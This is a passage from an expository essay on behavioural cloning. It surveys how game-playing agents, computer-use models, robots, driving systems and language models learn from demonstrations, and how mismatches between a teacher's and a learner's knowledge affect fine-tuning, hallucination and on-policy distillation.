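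AlphaStar then trained for 44 days, with a reward for winning, against other versions of itself, including some whose only purpose was to find its weaknesses. Its final ratings with the game's three races ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, higher than those of 99.8% of ranked players.

Practice alone would not have achieved this, at least not as quickly. Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of using human data in a smaller experiment, with one map and one pairing of races. They measured strength in Elo ratings, setting the rating of a program that never acts to zero.

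| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the clone's action probabilities | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

Without a penalty for drifting away from human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the clone's rating. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that fights well with ground troops. If it switches to aircraft, it does worse at first, because aircraft help it win only after thousands of correct steps. A reward for winning therefore discourages the switch. The penalty keeps human strategies in use long enough for the program to become good at them.

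AlphaStar also used privileged information during practice. The part of the program that estimated who was winning could see the opponent's observations as well as its own, but the policy never received them. In a separate test, adding the opponent's observations raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%.

### Counter-Strike: teachers who could hear footsteps

Practice is much slower in *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a first-person shooter, than in *Doom*, an older game that researchers often use. *Counter-Strike* runs at about 200 frames a second on a modern graphics processor, while *Doom* can run at 7,000 on a single ordinary processor. In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) had one copy of the game to test on and relied on cloning alone.

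"Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning" used a script that joined public servers as a spectator and recorded whichever player was doing best, for a total of 95 hours. The servers didn't reveal which keys the players pressed, so hand-written rules inferred the actions from changes in position, speed and ammunition. A player from the top 10% recorded another 3.3 hours on a machine that logged every key press and mouse movement.

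The players on the public servers could hear gunshots and footsteps and see a radar map, whereas the clone received only the middle of the screen, without sound. If a player heard an enemy behind him and turned round, the recording showed him turning for no visible reason. For the 3.3 hours of controlled recordings, Pearce and Zhu muted the sound, covered the radar and allowed the player only the actions that the network could produce.

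The table gives results for a simplified version of the game with no long-term objectives. The opponents were the game's built-in computer players, set to medium difficulty.

| Player | Kills per minute, computer opponents | Kills per death, computer opponents | Kills per minute, human opponents | Kills per death, human opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of public play | 2.23 | 1.04 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
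| Same clone after the controlled recordings | 3.72 | 2.09 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
| Casual human player | 3.51 | 2.48 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| Strong human player | 7.80 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 2.34 |

The controlled recordings doubled the clone's kill rate against people and brought it close to the casual player's. The matched view and controls may have helped, but the new recordings also contained the actual key presses instead of guesses, and came from one skilled player instead of a mixture of players. Pearce and Zhu made all these changes together, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single change.

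In some of the controlled recordings, the game also ran at half speed, which gave the player twice as long to react. This made the teacher's abilities less like an ordinary person's, but the network could copy the quicker play because it doesn't have a person's reaction time.

The clone also copied habits that made sense only for its teachers. It sometimes paused in the middle of a turn, as a person does when the mouse reaches the edge of its pad, and it occasionally shot at chickens. It rarely reacted to the red marks that signal incoming damage, which were missing from the 95 hours because the game doesn't show them to spectators.

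A clone trained only on stretches of play with one type of rifle, 28% of the public recordings, did better with that rifle than a clone trained on all the recordings. Pearce and Zhu believe this is because different weapons call for different styles of play. Players with sniper rifles, for example, move around less. A sniper does not fit the symmetric-teacher assumption, because a sniper has different equipment from the learner and therefore a different set of useful actions.

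The public recordings were still valuable. Pearce and Zhu estimate that a clone trained without them would have needed about 20 hours of controlled recordings to match one trained on the public recordings and only two hours of controlled ones. But even the best clone navigated badly in a part of the map that people rarely visit, and about once every ten minutes it got into a position it couldn't recover from.

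### Minecraft: 70,000 hours of video

*Minecraft* is a game with no fixed goal, in which players gather materials and make things from them. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a clone to play it, mainly on web videos, which show what players did but not which keys they pressed. To fill in the missing actions, the researchers first paid people to play while a program logged what they pressed. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers an action from the pictures before and after it, and it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. They then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of web video and trained the clone on the result.

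An action is easier to infer afterwards than to predict. If an inventory opens in the next frame, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. A clone has to predict the key press before the inventory opens, without knowing what the player wants. Baker and colleagues found that the labelling model needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone. As little as 100 hours of paid play, which they estimated would cost about $2,000, would probably have been enough to train the labelling model.

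The clone used a mouse and keyboard and chose 20 actions a second, like the people it copied, but it wasn't given their goals. One player may be building a house while another explores a cave, and the video doesn't always make clear which goal a player has. No one could tell the clone what to do either, because its only input was the pictures it had seen so far.

The clone learned to cut down trees, swim, hunt and make simple objects, but it made slow progress. Crafting tables are an early step towards most other things in the game, and the clone made an average of 0.19 of them in an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Because these are averages, the clone may have been able to make a table but usually done something else.

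Further cloning on narrower recordings greatly changed its behaviour. Videos of the first few minutes of a game, labelled by the model, multiplied the number of crafting tables it made by 2.5. Recordings of paid players who had ten minutes to build a basic house multiplied it by 213, to about 40 tables an hour. That is seven times the paid players' own rate, so the number of tables can't be a measure of skill. The larger increase may come from copying people who all had the same goal. But the house-building recordings also differed in using paid players and in logging their actions instead of inferring them, so the comparison doesn't establish that the shared goal was the cause.

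Baker and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game, with rewards for the items needed along the way. A program that began without any cloning made almost no progress. Collecting one log requires attacking a tree for 60 steps in a row, which a program that attacks at random half the time would do about once in 10¹⁸ tries. A program that began as a clone and had trained further on videos of early play did far better.

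| Item obtained within ten minutes | Clone after reinforcement learning | People given the same objective |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% of games | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

As with AlphaStar, the program needed a penalty for moving away from the clone's behaviour. Without the penalty, it stopped improving after the first few items. Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to do the later steps while practising the earlier ones, before the later ones had earned any reward.

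All this practice took about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or roughly 217,000 hours, which is about three times the length of the videos the program had learned from. In *Minecraft*, cloning made practice productive by bringing the first rewards within reach, but it didn't replace practice.

Later *Minecraft* systems have needed much less practice. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes a system that uses one network to decide what should happen and another to choose the actions that make it happen. The first learns from about 3,000 hours of recorded play to predict video. The second learns from 140 hours of its own play to turn the predicted video into mouse and keyboard actions. The paper estimates OpenAI's practice at 230,000 hours. The systems differ in their methods and tests, so these figures don't show how much practice a clone needs to reach a given level.

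Baker and colleagues also had trouble judging the clone from its training loss. The clone's error on the paid players' recordings began to rise after 7 of the 30 passes through the data, but it didn't play noticeably worse. Park and Levine saw the same thing with their simulated robot arm.

### Many games at once

Recent collections cover far more games. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) use videos that show a live picture of the player's gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. A program reads the buttons and joysticks from this picture instead of inferring the player's actions from their effects. They collected 71,000 hours of such video and kept 40,000, from more than 1,000 games.

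Each step in preparing this data was meant to stop the clone from learning the wrong thing. A clone trained on all 71,000 hours chose to do nothing too often, so the researchers kept only segments in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. They also blanked out the on-screen gamepad, because the network could otherwise have read the player's inputs from it.

The teachers and the learner all used the same gamepad layout, but the same button didn't always do the same thing. Players can reassign buttons and change how strongly the game responds to the joystick, and the video doesn't show their settings. The data may therefore contain different actions for two players in the same situation with the same intention. The program that reads the gamepad also makes mistakes. In tests it read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames and was less accurate for the joysticks.

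Magne and colleagues tested the clone on 30 tasks in ten games without training it for any particular game. They report success rates that vary by game but are well above zero. In a more controlled test, they left one game out of the collection, trained the clone on the rest, and then gave it a limited amount of data from the missing game. They compared it with a network that had the same design, the same data from that game and the same amount of computation, but no earlier training. The earlier training improved task completion by 10% on average across the different amounts of data. With 30 hours of data, the improvement reached 52% for one type of task. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%.

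This is good evidence that play in other games is useful. It is weaker evidence about mismatched teachers, because the tests excluded two likely problems. Magne and colleagues chose tasks in which the opening picture makes the goal clear, so the clone rarely had to guess a hidden one. They also paused the game while the network computed its next actions, so being slow did not put it at a disadvantage.

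*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained on over 8,300 hours of play with directly recorded key presses and mouse movements. The program runs in real time on a consumer graphics processor, and the paper reports that it is competitive with human players in a variety of 3D games. The paper also concludes that causal reasoning improves as cloning is scaled up. If this holds generally, larger clones should be less prone to the copycat problem, in which a clone relies on its own previous action. *Cortex* (2026), which describes a small clone for the game *Quake*, reports that Yue and Salia's data also included correction trajectories. These supply the recoveries that ordinary demonstrations lack, so the program's success isn't purely a result of recording more ordinary play.

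A larger dataset isn't necessarily better. *AceAction-5M* (2026) contains about 5,180 hours of play in several shooting games and *Minecraft*. Over 2,100 of those hours come from full-time staff with at least a specified rank in the game, so the designers know something about the teachers' skill. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) clones only 150 hours of synthetic demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning or DAgger. It starts from a model already trained on text and images, whereas some other systems start from scratch. The paper reports about 20,000 hours of play for another system, Game-TARS, plus 2,000 for a later stage of training.

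Comparing such totals can be misleading. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* estimates the hours in some collections by counting pictures, and warns that overlapping clips and menu screens make these estimates rough. An hour of constant key presses also contains more decisions than an hour of waiting. A system trained on fewer hours may perform better because it has better-labelled data, a stronger starting model or easier tests, and the totals don't show which.

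### Telling the clone its role and its task

Recordings of two people working together contain two different roles. DeepMind's *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) separated these roles during data collection. Two people entered a virtual playroom full of toys and furniture. One, the setter, received a prompt such as "ask the other player to lift something" and made up an instruction for the other, the solver, to carry out. The researchers recorded 610,608 episodes averaging 55 seconds, or about 9,300 hours of shared play.

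The records show who gave each instruction and who followed it, so a network can learn either role. Without that label, a clone might respond to a request for a toy by asking for one itself.

The agents controlled their virtual bodies much as the players did, but they couldn't know everything the players knew. In one episode, the setter looked at a toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver lifted a keyboard beside the same table instead. The recording contains a sensible response to the words, though probably not the one the setter meant.

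The researchers improved the agents' behaviour beyond what cloning alone achieved by adding training objectives for the network and letting each agent interact with another learned agent in the role of the human. They used ideas from inverse reinforcement learning to make those interactions more like the ones between people. In some of the tests, people judged the agents by watching them or playing with them.

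A later DeepMind system, *SIMA 2* (2025), follows instructions in many commercial games. It receives the screen image and controls a keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's internal state. Most of its gameplay data consists of recordings of people playing, each paired with a text instruction, so the network doesn't have to infer the player's task from the image alone.

In Google DeepMind's own evaluation, SIMA 2 substantially closes the gap with human players. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is due to cloning, because SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, which had already learned a great deal about language, images and probably some of the games. To preserve that knowledge, the designers mixed the gameplay data with the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on.

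SIMA 2 can also improve without new demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks in an unfamiliar game and another scores SIMA 2's attempts. SIMA 2 then trains on those attempts. Nobody has to write a reward function for every task, but if the scoring model scores a failed attempt as a success, SIMA 2 may learn to repeat the failure.

### Recordings of people using computers

In office software, as in games, a person and a program can use the same screen, mouse and keyboard. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, a clone trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings. The company first trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of recordings by paid workers, then used it to infer the actions in the rest. All the figures and results are the company's own.

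A screen recording captures what the user saw on the screen, but it leaves out other information she acted on, such as a phone call telling her which invoice to change or a note beside her keyboard. The recording may also start too late to show why she is doing something. FDM-1 reduces this second problem by representing video compactly enough to take in nearly two hours at a time. Standard Intelligence says that OpenAI's *Minecraft* model had only six seconds of context. A longer context still can't supply information that never appeared on the screen.

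The company also compared inferred labels with the paid workers' logged actions. Clones trained on inferred labels did better at moving the mouse and operating menus and buttons, but they learned typing more slowly, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. There was less logged data and it came from a different group of people, so the company was not comparing two sets of labels for the same recordings.

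Even the delay between the screen and the mouse can create a mismatch. A person can slow down and wait for a sluggish cursor, but the recordings contain no network lag, so FDM-1 had no examples of this to learn from. Standard Intelligence therefore reduced the time between capturing the screen and carrying out an action to 11 milliseconds.

### Robots: the same motors, a different view

Few robot builders could give a clone as much practice as it can get in a game. A single robot would need 25 years of continuous operation to match the 217,000 hours that OpenAI's program spent in *Minecraft*, and a hundred robots would need three months. Demonstrations are also harder to get, because people don't upload videos of themselves operating robot arms as they do of themselves playing games.

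Teleoperated demonstrations at least fit the robot's body and controls, so the designer doesn't need to work out which robot action corresponds to a bend of the human wrist. Gao and colleagues call this mapping from the data source to the robot's controls "action correspondence".

A person teleoperating a robot may see things that the robot's cameras don't. Suppose she stands beside the table while the robot reaches for a mug, and the arm blocks the robot's camera just before the gripper closes. She can still see the handle and adjusts the grip. The clone's training data then pairs images of the back of the arm with adjustments that sometimes go left and sometimes right, and the clone averages them, as the corridor robot averages the driver's reactions to footsteps. If the operator works only from the robot's cameras, as the person in the peg experiment did, she has to move the arm out of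 the way or try a grip that doesn't depend on seeing the handle, and the clone can learn to do the same.

The teacher may be able to feel more than the robot, or less. A person who guides the arm by hand may feel the mug start to slip and tighten the grip. If the robot has no touch sensors, the recording shows a tighter grip for no apparent reason. If the robot does have touch sensors but its operator uses a joystick that gives no feedback, she can't respond to a slip until she sees it, so the recordings don't contain the quick response that the sensors would make possible. More data from her would make the clone better at copying her slower response.

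The sensors also don't always show whether an action worked. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. Closed fingers don't prove that the gripper is holding the cup. The miss could be due to a wrong position estimate, a poor grip or a late movement, and an operator may see the cause at once and correct it. The clone needs recordings that include such failures and corrections, and observations that distinguish one cause from another. If it has only smooth, successful runs, it may carry an empty gripper to the shelf.

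Practice by the robot itself can be particularly useful here. An operator can supply the missing corrections, much as the teacher does in DAgger. Reinforcement learning could find a grip that works better with the robot's own sensors than the operator's grip does, but the robot would need a reliable way to tell a secure grip from a failed one.

### Learning from videos of human hands

Videos of people handling objects are far easier to collect than teleoperated demonstrations, but people and robots have different bodies. A gripper with two flat jaws can't roll a pencil the way a hand can between its fingers, so, unlike with *Minecraft* videos, there may be no matching action to infer.

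One way round this is to use the videos to teach the robot what to look at, and other data to teach it the actions. Gao and colleagues describe R3M, which learns from human videos how to represent pictures, using the order of events in a video and the match between the video and a written description. A picture of a hand nearing a drawer and one of the drawer open then get different representations, even if the kitchen looks much the same in both. A robot policy can use these representations in place of raw pictures.

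This avoids copying the hand's movements, but the robot still has to learn its own. Gao and colleagues note that transferring such features requires robot data or a suitable way to convert them into actions. Video also leaves out information that the person had. It shows fingers closing around an egg but not how hard they press, so a robot that matched the positions exactly could still break the egg.

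When a robot trained partly on human video does well, it can be hard to say why. The robot may have learned something about how to handle objects from the video, or it may only have become better at recognising them. To find out, one would have to keep the robot demonstrations fixed and compare training on human video with training on an equal amount of video of the same objects with nobody handling them.

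### Cars: recording the recoveries

A car with sensors and a computer can record a person driving it in ordinary traffic with the same steering, brakes and engine that the clone will control. Such recordings can be plentiful, while a half-trained clone practising on a public road could kill someone. Cars therefore fit the claim about cloning better than most games do.

Recordings of human driving also have a serious gap, because competent drivers stay in their lane and so seldom show how to get back into it. Dean Pomerleau, who developed the early driving network ALVINN, shifted and rotated the camera pictures in software so that the vehicle seemed to be off to one side or pointing the wrong way. He labelled each altered picture with the steering that would bring the vehicle back. The network learned to recover without anyone having to swerve on purpose.

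Training on altered pictures works because a designer can use geometry to calculate how a car that is half a metre too far to the right should steer back to the middle of the road. It is harder to invent a picture of what would have happened if the car had pulled out in front of a cyclist, because the cyclist would have reacted. The altered pictures also help only with compounding error. If the driver slowed down because she heard a siren, shifting the picture doesn't give the learner that sound.

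In the simulator experiments, changing a rule-based driver so that it ignored what the learner couldn't see made its clone much better. A developer who records ordinary drivers has no such rules to change, but can give the clone more information by adding microphones and cameras on all sides. The car may then detect some things the driver missed. The driver also knows where the car is going, so the clone needs the route as well.

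Standard Intelligence's FDM-1 has also driven a car. After training on screen recordings, the network learned to steer from less than an hour of driving data. It steered by pressing the arrow keys in a web page, which made driving another form of computer use. The company says the network drove round a block in San Francisco.

Before it was trained on the driving data, FDM-1 reportedly predicted the right key half the time when the choice was between left, right and no key. Guessing evenly would be right a third of the time, but a driver on a straight road presses nothing most of the time, so always predicting no key might do as well as FDM-1 or better. The company compared FDM-1 with a network that represented video the same way but had no training on computer use. FDM-1 did better, which suggests that the screen recordings helped it predict key presses. The comparison doesn't show what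 matters on a road, which is how often a person would have needed to take over from either network.

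## Language models trained on answers written by people and by other models

A recording of a drive leaves out the siren that the driver heard, and a written answer leaves out even more. Someone who gives "Punta Gorda" as the capital of Toledo District may have grown up there, looked it up or guessed, but the text is the same in each case.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, say this is arguably a form of imitation, because the text records what people wrote. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same training on a smaller collection of questions and instructions, each followed by a good reply.

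Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the teacher is the writer. The loss is the same negative log-likelihood used to fit the corridor robot's policy. A 300-token reply has a horizon of 300 steps.

A language model is easier to train than a robot in two ways. The developer knows exactly where each action leads, because the next situation is the old text with one token added. The model can also practise without breaking anything, and a program can return to any point in a text and continue differently. Both advantages shrink when the text includes a customer's replies or web search results, and neither helps when the model and the writer of the training answers know different things.

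### When the writer knows more than the model, or less

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained this problem in a 2023 talk that The Decoder summarised. In his account, pre-training stores facts in the network, and fine-tuning teaches it what to do with them. If the fine-tuning data give "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*, and the network has already stored that fact, it learns to answer from stored facts. But if the data give *Solo* as the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the network has not stored that title, it learns to answer without the fact it needs. Training on the second answer encourages the network to hallucinate, or make things up, even though the answer is correct.

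Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) describes what happens when the teacher and the learner know different things. A model that imitates a better-informed teacher acts as confidently as if it had the teacher's information, while one that imitates a less informed teacher fails to use what it knows. For example, if a writer replies "I don't know" to a question the model could answer, the model learns to withhold the answer.

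Suppose the writers know the titles of all spin-off films, but the model can only narrow each title down to four equally likely candidates. Because the writers always give a title, the clone minimises its loss by policy averaging, giving each candidate a probability of 0.25 and "I don't know" a probability of zero. Now suppose the model knows the genre of every film, but the writers know only 60% of the genres and write "I don't know" for the rest. If nothing in a question shows whether the writers knew the answer, the clone says "I don't know" 40% of the time.

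Let a right answer score 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.

| Question | What the clone does | Clone's average score | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film title, known only to the writers | Always guesses, and is right a quarter of the time | −0.5 | 0, by always saying "I don't know" |
| Film genre, known to the model but not always to the writers | Answers 60% of the time | 0.6 | 1, by always answering |

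More answers from the same writers would not change these scores. Writers can't easily correct the problem either, because they don't know which facts the network has.

Reinforcement learning can help because it scores the model's own replies. With the scores above, answering is better than saying "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half. If a wrong answer scores −3, the chance has to exceed three quarters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) concludes from Schulman's argument that training a model to answer truthfully requires reinforcement learning. Schulman himself proposed using cloning to teach the model to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

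Goldberg overstates his argument when he says that it "provably holds", because, as he acknowledges, the network might memorise the title *Solo* without learning a general habit of guessing. Commenters on his essay raised further objections. One pointed out that fine-tuning the whole network can add the missing fact. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which supervised fine-tuning produced fewer hallucinations than either the base model or reinforcement learning. A third replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model.

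The teacher and the learner can also differ in ability. Gao gives the example of a person who is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator. A clone that sees the same sums but is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator just as rarely.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning data contain facts that the model lacks. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which facts the model already had, they asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, and 36% of the facts were unknown.

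They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size and tested it on other questions. In the table, the best stopping point is where the model did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. After 50 passes, the model had learned all its training examples.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Test facts the model had reliably known, best stopping point | Test facts the model had reliably known, 50 passes |
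|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed data sets, the unknown facts therefore did almost no harm if training stopped early. With longer training, accuracy fell in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned, by about 0.08 percentage points for each additional 1% of the data set that these facts made up. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were missing from the fine-tuning data.

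These results fit Schulman's argument, but they don't test it directly. He predicted that the model would guess when it had no answer, whereas the last two columns show it losing answers it used to have. Forgetting could produce the same decline without any new habit of guessing.

Another experiment by Gekhman and colleagues comes closer. They took a data set in which the model did not know half the facts and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". When training was stopped at the best point, the model answered only 59% of the test questions but got 62% of those right, compared with 43% when it answered every question. Over all the questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% and right answers fell from 43% to 36%. The model had become more cautious, but it also withheld some answers that it would otherwise have got right.

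Gekhman and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues that supports Schulman's prediction. When fine-tuned models were given questions they couldn't answer, their responses resembled the responses to unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. If those examples contain confident answers based on facts the model lacks, one would expect it to respond to other unfamiliar questions with confident guesses.

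### A habit of guessing, or interference between facts?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with three newer models and found the same pattern. They report mainly on the smallest, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had reliably known reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown ones. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

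Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the decline. The model might learn to answer regardless of what it knows, as Schulman argued. It might run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones.

To distinguish these, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names made from parts of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. After a million new facts, the place-like names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, while the identifiers reduced it by no more than 4. Names that were part place and part identifier had effects in between. With 10,000 facts, the loss increased with resemblance to real place names, from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

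Interference can explain this. If the network represents Bergadena and Milan similarly, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan. Limited capacity can't easily explain it, because both sets contained the same number of facts.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that the result is also hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation, because the model was learning equally unfamiliar facts in both cases. But habits can be specific to a kind of situation, so a model might learn to invent a country for any random identifier and still treat Italian cities as before. The tests also covered only facts that the model had known, so they don't show whether it became more willing to guess when it had no answer. The experiment is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but it doesn't settle Schulman's prediction about unfamiliar questions.

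Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting by penalising the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The drop in accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. AlphaStar and OpenAI's *Minecraft* program needed a similar penalty to keep what they had learned from people. The penalty also reduced forgetting when the model was trained on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and replies. Fine-tuning on 15,000 of these examples lowered accuracy on known facts from its peak by 7.4 points without the penalty and 1.7 points with it.

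### Copying another model's answers

Many fine-tuning collections contain replies written by a stronger model. Schulman's argument also applies to these replies, because the stronger model and the one being trained have learned different facts. According to The Decoder, he predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more. Goldberg adds that they may learn to decline questions that they could have answered but ChatGPT couldn't.

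*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) examined open-source models trained in this way. Imitation improved their style and their ability to follow instructions, but did not similarly improve their factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. People hired to compare the answers had trouble telling the imitations from the originals. The impression an answer makes is therefore a poor test of whether a clone has acquired its teacher's abilities.

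Later results were better when the copied text included the teacher's reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) reports scores on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, scored 55.5% and 69.7% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 such examples from another reasoning model, and it scored 60%.

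One reason may be that written reasoning shows the learner the intermediate steps. If a teacher gives only the answer 391 to 17 × 23, the learner has to produce it in one step. If the teacher first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, each step follows easily from text the learner can see. The newer models also started from stronger pre-training, so reasoning traces may not account for all of the difference from the 2023 results.

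### The learner writes and the teacher scores

A learner that copies fixed reasoning traces can still suffer from compounding error. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the learner generate the text while the teacher scores each token. It resembles DAgger, except that the teacher returns probabilities instead of a single correct action.

In Thinking Machines Lab's version, the learner writes a solution, and the teacher calculates how probable each of its tokens was given the text before it. Training reduces the average of

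$$\log \pi_{\text{learner}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1..t})$$

over the tokens that the learner writes. If both models gave a token a probability of 0.5, the difference is zero. If the learner gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.005, the difference is log 100, or about 4.6, and training makes the learner less likely to write that token there.

This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It penalises the learner for writing what the teacher probably wouldn't, whereas ordinary cloning penalises it for giving low probability to what the teacher writes. Suppose the teacher uses two methods equally often and the learner can manage only one. If the learner always uses that one, the reverse divergence is log 2, about 0.69. Under ordinary cloning, the loss grows without limit as the learner's probability of using the other method approaches zero, so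 the learner has to keep attempting a method it can't carry out.

In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, the learner was asked how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the phrases that began the arithmetic, so those phrases received large penalties, but the wrong final answer did not because it was predictable from the text before it. Reinforcement learning would have shown only that the answer was wrong.

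The method can be much cheaper than its alternatives. These are the results that Thinking Machines Lab quotes from the developers of Qwen3:

| Training | AIME'24 score | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text from a teacher | 55.0% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised the 60% model to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimates that continuing with fixed text would have taken between 9 and 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the teacher's text already existed. But it extrapolated the figure for fixed text instead of running that training. The comparison also leaves out the first 400,000 examples, which both methods need. Including these and the computation needed to generate them reduces the factor of 30 to a little over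 4.

Another reported saving, of 50 to 100 times compared with reinforcement learning, came from an experiment in which reinforcement learning had already produced the teacher. On-policy distillation then trained a fresh copy of the original network to match that teacher. The saving therefore applies only to reproducing what reinforcement learning has found, and doesn't count the training needed to find it in the first place.

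These savings don't necessarily contradict the finding of Foster and colleagues that interaction doesn't generally reduce the data a clone needs. Their result assumes that the learner can represent the teacher's policy, and a small network may be unable to represent a larger one's. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using on-policy distillation or something close to it.

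The teacher can also be an earlier version of the learner. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, which damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
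| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The teacher knew far less about the company than the learner did. This did no apparent harm, probably because none of the prompts were about the company, so the teacher's lack of knowledge did not show in its answers.

### The same model with the answer in front of it

On-policy self-distillation creates a difference in knowledge on purpose. A single network serves as both learner and teacher, but the teacher also receives privileged information, such as a worked solution. The learner writes its own attempt, and the teacher shows what it would have written next at each point. *VASPO* (2026) gives the usual loss as

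$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\Big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid h_t,z)\,\Big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\Big)\right].$$

Here h is the problem and the learner's text so far, z is the privileged information, and D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The bar over θ marks the teacher's copy of the network, which this loss does not adjust. The method's advantage is that it doesn't need a larger model as the teacher.

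The mismatch here is in ability, as with Gao's calculator, which makes this case different from that of the driver who hears footsteps. A mathematics problem usually determines its own solution, so the learner could in principle work out everything the solution contains. But until it can do so, it has to average the teacher's choices over cases it can't tell apart.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can do harm. Suppose a model's first answer is right four times in five, and at present it goes back to check 30% of its first answers. With the solution in view, the teacher checks right answers 2% of the time and wrong ones 90%. If the learner can't tell which of its answers are wrong, and D is the divergence that ordinary cloning minimises, the loss is lowest when it checks

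$$0.8\times 0.02+0.2\times 0.90=0.196,$$

or about 20% of all its answers. The teacher checks almost exactly where it should, but the learner now checks fewer of its wrong answers than before. If the learner has some sign that an answer is wrong, training can instead teach it to respond to that sign.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that self-distillation can make a model express less uncertainty while it reasons. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites work by Kaur and colleagues in which models that reason at length got worse because they stopped verifying and correcting themselves.

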